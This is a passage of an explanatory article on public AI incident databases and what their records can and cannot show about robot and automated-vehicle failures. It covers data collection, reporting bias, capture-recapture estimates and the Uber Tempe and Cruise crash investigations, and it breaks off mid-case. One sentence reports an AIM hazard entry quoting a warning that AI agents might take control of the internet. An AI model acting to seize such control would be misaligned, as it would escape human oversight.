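# Can public incident databases tell us how robots and physical agents fail?

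## What do public AI incident databases record, and how?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Comparable collections have existed in aviation and computer security for decades, but the AI versions are more recent. The best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID), opened in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger one, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

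Most entries concern software, such as deepfake scams, chatbots and invented legal citations, but a minority concern machines that move. *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), by Daniel Atherton, describes a batch of new AIID records that includes a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a public demonstration in Xinjiang, a delivery robot that reportedly drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago, and a robotaxi that entered a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. How much designers, insurers and regulators can learn from these records about how such machines fail depends on how an event becomes an entry, and on what the people or language models writing the entry count as an incident.

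### Incidents, hazards and physical agents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on how to define an AI incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses the definition in its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which describes an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, whether the harm is to people, property or the environment. Because the harm only has to be alleged, a public claim with adequate support qualifies without proof.

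The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident more strictly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet done so.

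These definitions classify near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) differently. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies as an AIID incident, since Atherton and McGregor give this case as an example of near harm. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because nobody was harmed. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, AIID's editors would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard contained it, but it could still meet the OECD's definition of a hazard. AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or come to light. McGregor, Paeth and Lam explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) that a backlog had built up of submissions that described risks but no event.

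A physical agent is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or applies force under some degree of software control, such as a robot arm, a mobile robot, a humanoid, a drone or an automated vehicle. The term is broader than "embodied AI", which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places where robotics overlaps with AI agents. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software, such as running commands or sending messages.) Many industrial arms lack the autonomy to count as embodied AI, and some may not count as AI at all. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system must infer from its input what output to produce, and a welding arm that repeats a fixed path infers little or nothing. If the arm crushes a worker, the accident may therefore never appear in an AI incident database, even if local news covers it thoroughly.

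Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, robot-hours worked or operations performed. It is the denominator of any failure rate, but neither AIID nor AIM collects it, so counts of their entries alone don't give failure rates.

### How AIID's editors build an entry

Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the design of AIID, which was modeled on two systems. One was the aviation accident database, where expert investigators examine each event, and the other was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly disclosed software flaw a number that anyone can cite. AIID had no such investigators, but it adopted the numbering and groups documents about the same event under a single incident number. By 2020, for example, Incident 3 included 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

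A small crash in Japan shows how an incident can enter a database. On November 9, 2026, the opening day of a trial service in the city of Toyooka, an autonomous bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit a stone wall. Nobody aboard was hurt. The city posted a notice that suspended the service and gave the cause as unknown. That notice is now the report attached to Incident 1825 on the front page of the AI Incident Database.

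A contributor fills in a form with the source's address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the new source to it as a further report. Otherwise, the editor opens a new incident number, chooses a date, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

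Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add later developments, such as lawsuits, recalls and regulators' notices, to the original event's record. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry months later, editors should attach the regulator's notice to the existing record. An AIID number therefore corresponds fairly well to one event, though editors sometimes put a whole campaign or series under a single number.

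According to Atherton and McGregor, AIID records public allegations and does not independently verify every factual claim, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Listing an AI system as "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, or that anyone has demonstrated a technical defect. In the Toyooka case, an editor can write that the bus hit a wall but cannot give a cause based on the notice.

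Most submissions come from a fairly small group of people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions up to spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. They found that most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to come across. Editors also search for incidents themselves. Atherton describes noticing manipulated election videos in Kosovo and then working backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovo entries. Of the 148 new incident numbers in his batch, added between May and July 2026, 18 are under physical-world autonomy, robotics and safety, a heading broad enough to include an earthquake-warning service for phones. He warns that such concentrations do not measure how often harm occurs,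 since they partly reflect what he and others happened to research.

### How language models build AIM

AIM does not yet take submissions, although the OECD is developing an open submission process. It draws instead on Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. AIM receives the clusters with AI-related tags, such as "self-driving car", which amount to about 1,000 a day.

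Language models then sort the clusters. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model, discards clusters that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o reads the summary of each remaining cluster and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then do the same for the individual articles, and if the articles disagree with the cluster's label, the cluster takes the most common label among them. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the details of harm, severity and country from three articles in prominent outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with any of them. The OECD does not verify the articles themselves. It reports around 10 entries a day in one passage and 30 in another.

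AIM can count the same robot accident more than once because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event. Press coverage of robot accidents tends to continue for months or years. For example, a collision in March may be followed by a regulator's letter in June and a lawsuit the next year. AIID's editors would keep all of that under one incident number, but AIM can record it as three entries unless its matching step links the articles.

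Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM's US entries for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. AIID had 12 matches on the same topic, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts covering many people at once. Neither database's total can therefore be read as a number of events. However, one topic is not enough to give a correction factor for robots, and reports of the same robot crash may be easier to match because a crash has a definite place and time.

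The labels in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also need careful reading. Hazards in its mid-September 2026 listing include a call for regulation by the UN human rights chief and a warning by the head of the AI company Anthropic that AI agents might take control of the internet. Both are statements about the future rather than physical near misses, such as a robot arm narrowly missing someone. The incidents include a Ukrainian naval drone that destroyed a Russian unmanned vessel, causing real harm but apparently doing what its operators wanted. A search of AIM for physical agents and property damage will therefore return working weapons alongside malfunctioning robots. AIID also accepts cases of deliberate misuse.

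### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

Another collection that comes up often is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. Its scope is looser than AIID's because it includes controversies, which need not involve a harmful event. McGregor cited Pownall's list in 2020 as one of the hand-kept collections that lacked stable identifiers, and also thanked him for submitting incidents to AIID. Because Pownall contributed to both collections, an event that appears in both has not necessarily been checked twice independently.

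The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID, so it has the same gaps in coverage. It began as a proof of concept in Simon Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), in which a language model reads AIID's reports and assigns each incident to categories of risk, cause and harm. This was needed because AIID's own optional category fields are filled in inconsistently, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026). The tracker now rates every incident on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Its developers report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but the evidence is thin because the pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI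 Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 incident reports.

### How large the databases are

Mengesha and colleagues recorded the sizes of both main databases at about the same time, in spring 2026. AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. AIM had about six times as many incidents as AIID, partly because it contains duplicates.

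Both have grown since. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 in early October. The total can also fall. A listing whose newest entry was dated September 16 showed about 17,048, several hundred fewer than one whose newest entry was two days older. The OECD has been relabeling its older entries with the current method, which may explain the drop. Anyone who quotes an AIM total should give the exact date.

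The newest AIID entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828, but entry numbers don't give the total number of incidents because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reported that month that its tracker had classified 1,600 incidents. In 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, gave a total of just over 1,200.

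### Three uses of incident data

People use incident records to show that a kind of failure happens, to show how common it is relative to other kinds, and to estimate its rate. Each use needs stronger data than the one before.

One well-supported entry is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. If a delivery robot hit a bus shelter because it failed to detect the glass, an engineer elsewhere can add glass to a test course. McGregor designed AIID with this use in mind. Unrecorded collisions would not make the recorded one less informative, but a false report would mislead engineers.

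For the other uses a little algebra helps. Let *E* be exposure, *h* the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and *p* the average number of database entries that each event produces. The number of entries *N* is then

*N* = *E* × *h* × *p*.

Mengesha and colleagues use the same factors to explain why raw counts mislead: how widely systems are deployed, how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to notice and report it. *p* is well below one for most events, because no journalist hears of them, but it can exceed one for a famous event in AIM.

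The ratio of entries for two kinds of failure matches the ratio of actual events only if *p*, the probability that an event leads to an entry, is the same for both. Suppose a database holds 50 robotaxi collisions and 5 injuries from warehouse robots. If half of all robotaxi collisions lead to an entry but only one in fifty warehouse injuries does, there were 100 collisions and 250 injuries, so the injuries were more common despite having fewer entries.

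Estimating a rate is even harder because the rearranged formula, *h* = *N* / (*E* × *p*), requires an actual value for *p* and a measure of exposure, *E*. An archive of news stories provides neither. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator.

In the chatbot example, the number of incident entries, the amount of harm and the rate of harm changed very differently. Between 2024 and 2025, matching AIID entries rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the underlying harm separately, largely from usage figures that OpenAI had published. They estimated that conversations in which US users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million.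 The share that went badly therefore fell from about 60 percent to about a third. The estimates rest on strong simplifications, and the team rated its confidence as medium. Still, a reader with only the database would have concluded that chatbots had become far more dangerous per use, while the better evidence suggests they had become less dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If *p* stays constant, it cancels in comparisons between years, so trends may be usable even if levels are not. Assuming a constant *p* is reasonable for a register with fixed reporting rules, but much harder to defend for a collection in which one editor's interest in Kosovo can greatly change which incidents are added in a quarter.

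### Official reports that the public does not see

The direct way to raise *p* and learn its value is to require companies to report incidents. US regulators already require reports of some vehicle crashes and workplace injuries. AI-specific laws have started to require reports too, but these go to officials and mostly aren't made public.

The main example of mandatory incident reporting is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will also receive some serious incident reports under its newly expanded supervisory powers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to consolidate these reports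 or share them with the public. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, are narrower, applying only to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires public disclosure.

Article 73 will also have little effect on robots for some time. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to another summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is outside those sections, so its own date did not formally change. But Chapter III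 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, providers have little to report.

Coverage will be patchy even then, because it depends on which product law governs the machine:

| Machine | Position under Article 73, going by the Act's 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Factory robot | Covered if machinery law stays on the Act's main product list (Annex I, Section A), and if the AI is a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment |
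| Automated car or drone | Outside, since vehicle and aviation law are on a separate list (Section B) |
| Surgical robot | Only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own reporting system |

The entry for factory robots is the least settled. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules made the requirements confusing and tangled. The Omnibus now directs the European Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, which high-risk requirements may be limited where a product law on the main list already protects people equally well. Even if Article 73 continues to cover factory robots fully, reports filed under it would not by themselves add anything to AIID or AIM. If a robot injured someone in 2029, the manufacturer would report it to a national authority, and the injury would reach the databases only if a journalist,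 a court or the company made it public.

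## Which robot failures reach a database built from news?

Probably only a small share of robot accidents become database entries, because an accident can be lost at any of several steps. Mengesha and colleagues describe six as filters. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and must recognize it as a failure of an AI system (attribution). Someone must make a record that survives (recording), and the record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

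### Two accidents and six filters

Suppose a humanoid robot falls over at a public show on the same day that a robot arm in a warehouse crushes a worker's finger. Only the worker gets hurt, but the fall is far more likely to appear in a database built from news.

Detection is easy in both cases, since an audience sees the fall and the worker feels the injury. Attribution is harder for the finger injury. Spectators will call the humanoid an AI robot whether or not its software caused the fall, while a supervisor may record the finger injury as an ordinary machinery accident or blame the worker for reaching in. This wording matters for AIM because, according to the OECD, its news supplier passes on only events that "include AI concepts". If a local paper reports only that a man hurt his hand in a machine, the story may be excluded before any language model processes it.

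Both accidents leave records, but different people hold them. Audience members film the fall on their phones and post it within minutes. The employer records the finger injury in its injury log, and a clinic may also have a file on it. A regulator may receive a report if the injury is severe enough, but the employer has little reason to tell a journalist, and the worker may worry about losing their job.

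Companies rarely report AI incidents publicly and voluntarily. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33 of these incidents, or less than 2 percent. The filings are meant for investors, so they are unlikely to mention a single crushed finger, but they are among the few public documents in which companies have to describe their AI risks.

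Whether a failure is recorded depends heavily on the database. AIM would probably pick up press coverage of the fall automatically, whereas AIID would need a contributor or editor to come across it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. AIM supplied 24 times as many as AIID, although it had only about six times as many incidents overall in spring 2026. Part of the gap may come from which copy the team kept when it removed duplicates, but the two databases clearly don't cover every topic in the same proportions.

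A database's scope rules can admit a robot's fall that hurts nobody and exclude a finger injured by a robot arm. The OECD's AIM has an entry, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, about robots that crashed into barriers or broke at the waist. AIM's language model classified it as an incident because the damage to the robots counted as harm to property. The injured finger would count as harm under any definition, but an arm that repeats a fixed path may not count as AI.

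Some invented pass rates show how much the six filters can remove together. If an event has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter it reaches, its chance of becoming an entry is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. At 50 percent per filter, the chance is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. One very low pass rate can reduce the chance as much as six moderate ones. Five filters at 90 percent and one at 2 percent give 0.9⁵ × 0.02, or 1.2 percent. The crushed-finger incident probably faces such a filter, since several people know about it but none of them has much reason to publish it. If every event that passes all six filters produces exactly one entry, the product of the pass rates is *p*, the average number of entries per event.

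Mengesha and colleagues expect the highest pass rates for sudden, dramatic and novel harms to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Their example is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. They expect the lowest pass rates for slow, diffuse harms in places that keep few records. By that reasoning, a worker whose back gives out after years of keeping pace with warehouse robots is even less likely to appear than the worker with the crushed finger, because there is no single event to report.

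### Nineteen robot entries

Two web searches on December 6, 2026 returned a small sample of the databases' entries on robots, seven from AIID and twelve from AIM. The queries were "incidentdatabase.ai entities humanoid robots incidents implicated systems" and "oecd.ai incidents robot injured worker factory AI incident". A dash in the table means that the entry's summary names no country.

| Setting | Country | What the entry describes | Harm | Database |
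|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public show | China | Humanoid kicked a boy during a performance in Xinjiang, 2026 | Blow to the abdomen, not serious | AIID |
| Public show | China | Humanoid hit an elderly spectator in Chengdu; another fell on stage in Shenzhen | Injury | AIM |
| Public show | China | Humanoid lunged at a festival visitor in Tianjin, 2025 | Risk of injury | AIM |
| Public show | Saudi Arabia | Humanoid allegedly groped a reporter, 2024 | Unwanted contact | AIM |
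| Public show | – | Atlas humanoid fell off a conference stage, 2017 | Fall of the robot | AIID |
| Preparations for a show | China | Several humanoids crashed, broke or thrashed in Beijing, 2026 | Property damage | AIM |
| Test | China | Humanoid kicked an engineer, 2025 | Pain | AIM |
| Test | China | Humanoid thrashed near an engineer, May 2025 | Computer knocked over | AIM |
| Test | – | Humanoid thrashed while hanging from a crane, July 2025 | Equipment damage, near miss | AIM |
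| Factory | China | Robot attached to a crane thrashed near workers, May 2025 | Property damage | AIM |
| Factory | – | Robots malfunctioned near workers during tests, May 2025 | Property damage | AIM |
| Factory | US | Robot injured an engineer at Tesla's Texas plant, 2021 | Injury | AIID and AIM |
| Factory | India | Worker died after an accident with an industrial robot, 2021 | Death | AIID |
| Distribution center | South Korea | Robot crushed a man who was inspecting its sensor | Death | AIID |
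| Office complex | US | Security robot fell into a fountain, 2017 | Fall of the robot | AIID |
| War | Ukraine | Trial of humanoid soldier robots, 2026 | None reported | AIM |
| Lawsuit | US | Engineer alleged that Figure AI's humanoids could fracture a skull, 2025 | None reported | AIM |
| Proposal | US | Manufacturer proposed Taser-armed drones for schools | None | AIID |
| Street, home, hospital | | Not searched | | |

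The wording of the searches affected which cases they returned. One search was for humanoids and the other for injured factory workers, so the table doesn't show how common either is. AIID has entries on delivery robots and robotaxis, so the last row doesn't show that the databases lack such cases. For a fuller sample, readers can search AIID's text or download the whole database through links in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, and they can filter AIM with the advanced search on the OECD site. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM allows downloads of only 100 results at a time, so they split their searches by date and combined the results.

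Even in this small sample, entries do not match robot failures one to one. Three entries describe no robot failure: the trial in Ukraine, the lawsuit and the drone proposal. The three AIM entries from May 2025 are dated within five days of each other and all describe a robot going out of control during a test or on a crane, so they may well come from the same footage. The single entry for Chengdu and Shenzhen combines two accidents in different cities involving different robots.

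The two databases also differ by country. Six of AIM's twelve entries describe events in China, against one of AIID's seven. Language probably explains some of this. The OECD entry on the engineer whom a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked lists 21 articles, 20 of them in Chinese. (Even that list needs care. The language model labeled four of the 21 as mere background, including a forecast of technology trends, and labeled another a hazard because it reported no injury.)

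Only the injury at Tesla's Texas factory appeared in both databases. It happened in 2021, but AIM's entry dates from late December 2023, when the press took up the story. According to the OECD summary, Tesla had reportedly concealed the injury for two years. Fortune (2023) cited an analysis of federal data that found nearly one in 21 workers at the factory had been injured in 2022. The case also shows how loosely an incident can be attributed to AI once it is in the news. AIM included it on the basis of its model's description of the machine as "likely AI-enabled or automated".

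### Fountains, factories and the number of reports

On July 17, 2017, a Knightscope security robot rolled down some steps and into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC. Nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Database holds 29 reports on the event, many with headlines joking about a suicidal robot. Its entry on the 44-year-old man who died after the accident at a car parts plant in India has one report, from the Indian Express.

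Report counts don't show that the fountain got 29 times as much attention as the death. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports and found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. The database's designers had expected the number of reports to reflect public interest because they assumed many people would each send in an article. But one prolific contributor often submits most of the reports on an incident. One such contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time.

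The number of reports in an entry is therefore a minimum count of the articles published, and a low number may only mean that somebody stopped looking. At least 29 articles appeared about an accident that hurt nobody. The number about the death in India is unknown, and some may have been in Hindi or Marathi. In other entries, too, the number of reports doesn't depend simply on whether the incident was comic or tragic. AIID has 27 reports on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany and 27 on a security robot that ran over a small child in a shopping mall, but only two on the Atlas humanoid that fell off a stage two weeks before the fountain accident.

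Richards and colleagues concluded that AIID's incidents are neither complete nor representative, for two main reasons. First, journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial, and their coverage favors some groups of victims over others. Second, people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost always through articles in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) had found a similar concentration in data from May 2024. Seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70 percent of AIID's incidents. The eight websites that supplied the most reports, led by the Guardian with 143, all publish in English. In AIAAIC, 47 percent of entries concerned the United States alone and 6 percent China.

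The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) had little choice but to rely on the press. According to AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, but no such duty existed for intelligent systems, so the collection began with incidents that had gained "sufficient notoriety". Which incidents become well known changes with the interests of the press. An analysis on the AIID site found that by 2019 the reports had shifted from "robotic mishaps", which affected relatively few people, to subjects such as predictive policing. A drop in robot entries around that time would not have shown that robots had become safer, because the bias in press coverage can change from year to year.

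Companies seldom supply the information missing from news reports. AIID's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, a label meant for official statements by developers or operators, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were such statements. One of the five was a field report published after the accident with the child in the mall.

### Estimating the missing events from two lists

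The number of recorded events is at best a lower bound on the number that happened. Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so severe that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. For robots, a careful reader would still merge duplicates and remove proposals and lawsuits before relying on the count. Where two lists exist, the reader can sometimes estimate how many events both missed.

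Biologists use such a method, known as capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. With lists of events, an event that appears on both lists plays the part of a marked fish. If the lists have *a* and *b* entries, and *m* events appear on both, the estimated total is

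*T* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If one list has 60 robot accidents, another has 90, and 45 are on both, then the longer list contains 45 of the shorter list's 60 accidents, or 75 percent. If it also contains 75 percent of all accidents, the total is 90 / 0.75, or 120. The two lists together hold 60 + 90 − 45 = 105 different accidents, so an estimated 15 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that accidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. AIID and AIM break this assumption because both rely mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially. Press coverage makes an accident more likely to appear in both databases, and accidents without it are likely to be missing from both.

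Take the same lists again, but suppose that 1,000 accidents really happened and that the press covered 120 of them. One database records half of the covered accidents, which is 60, and the other records three quarters, which is 90. If they choose independently among the covered accidents, 45 will be on both lists. The formula again gives 120, and misses the 880 accidents that never made the news. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. Let *N* be the true total, *c* the share that the press covers, and *s* and *t* the shares of covered events that the two databases record. Then

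*T* = (*Ncs* × *Nct*) / *Ncst* = *Nc*.

The shares *s* and *t* cancel, so better collection by either database cannot correct the estimate. The method recovers only the number of accidents in the news. In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because famous accidents are more likely than obscure ones to be in both databases, which raises the overlap.

Other errors push the estimate up. If a researcher fails to recognize 15 of the 45 shared accidents because the summaries differ, *m* falls to 30 and the estimate rises from 120 to 180. Duplicates in AIM inflate *b*, and lists that specialize in different languages overlap less than independent lists would. The sample above has seven entries from one list, twelve from the other and one shared event, so the formula gives 84. That figure is too unreliable to use, because a second shared event would have halved it to 42 and several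 of the entries don't describe accidents.

A useful second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as workplace inspectors, insurers or hospitals. Both lists would also need to cover the same kind of event. A register that includes injuries from any industrial arm would overlap little with a database limited to AI systems, even if each were complete by its own rules.

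### What a biased collection can still reveal

The entries are still useful to engineers, because one sound entry can show that a kind of failure is possible. The AI Incident Database entry on the boy in Xinjiang describes a humanoid performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers. An organizer who reads it can put up barriers without knowing the injury rate at robot shows. The entry is less useful to the robot's designers, because nobody has established why the robot kicked.

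Richards and colleagues defend a related use, which is to compare similar documented cases without making claims about all AI incidents. For example, they noticed that journalists tended to blame the company when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, whereas in most crashes of automated vehicles the blame falls on the human driver. Such comparisons don't need a representative sample of crashes, but selection can still distort them. If crashes into fire trucks make the news because they anger people, anger will look like the typical response even if most such crashes draw little reaction.

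The defense works best for failures that happen often or in public. If each failure of a certain kind has a probability *p* of becoming an entry, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* failures does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the invented pass rate of 53 percent, the first entry will usually appear after one or two failures. At 1.6 percent, it takes 64 failures on average, and the chance that the database still has no entry after 64 is more than one in three. A news-based collection can therefore give early warning that humanoids kick bystanders at shows, but its warning that a certain gripper crushes fingers may come very late.

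For some kinds of failure, *p* may be practically zero, for instance if every case ends in a confidential settlement or if everyone involved mistakes it for operator error. More accidents will not bring such a failure to light, but a lawsuit sometimes does. The OECD entry on Figure AI exists because a former engineer sued, claiming that the company had fired him after he warned that its humanoids could fracture a human skull. That allegation could become public without an accident, but only because an employee was willing to sue.

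## Does a database entry say what went wrong?

A database entry usually records what a machine did and whom it hurt, but seldom why the machine did it. Official investigators have examined a few of the recorded events in detail, and their findings show how much the entries leave out. Two well-documented cases are the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a robotaxi crash in San Francisco in 2023.

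### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Such a system does all the driving within set conditions. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The AI Incident Database entry *Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona* reports in one sentence that an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, then links to 25 press reports. A machine-applied label gives the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness" and the main cause as AI.

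The independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. It published its findings 20 months after the crash, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. A count of causes based on AIID's label would put this death under AI, although the investigators put a human lapse first.

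They did not clear the software, however. Its log shows how it classified Herzberg as she crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
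| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. So although the sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, for about four seconds the software, which never classified her as a pedestrian, did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

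The braking design then took up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would set off extreme maneuvers. The car traveled about 60 feet in that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It started doing so 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

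The NTSB also listed weaknesses at Uber and in Arizona's oversight. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators looking at their phones. According to Fortune (2019), the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. Most were minor, but in one a car drove into a bollard. State authorities had not asked the companies for this information.

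A patient reader could find parts of this in the press reports that AIID links to. Several mention the operator's phone, and one from The Register explains that the software wasn't designed to detect jaywalkers. But the first report on the list places Herzberg at a crosswalk, though there was none there, and nothing on the page points out the error. Other early accounts were also unreliable. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported that, the day after the crash, the local police chief thought Uber was probably not to blame. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* gave the speed limit as 35 miles per hour, but it was 45.

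None of the 25 linked reports is the NTSB's own. The newest article on the list dates from 2022, so timing doesn't explain the omission. AIID's editors can attach official documents, as they did with the city's notice about the bus in Toyooka. A link to the NTSB report would give readers its findings on perception, braking, the operator and the company.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In the Cruise case, the early accounts left out the most important fact, that the car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

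Reuters' *US agency, California gathering details of accident involving robot taxi and pedestrian* (2023), published the next day, doesn't mention the dragging. Its account of the collision came from Cruise, which said the taxi had been unable to stop in time. The fire department added that the car had stopped on top of the pedestrian, which was true but left out that it had stopped twice. Cruise had let Reuters and other outlets view a video of the crash, and Reuters described the video as consistent with the company's statement. Deliso (2023), in *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle*, also relied on Cruise to explain how the woman had ended up in front of the taxi.

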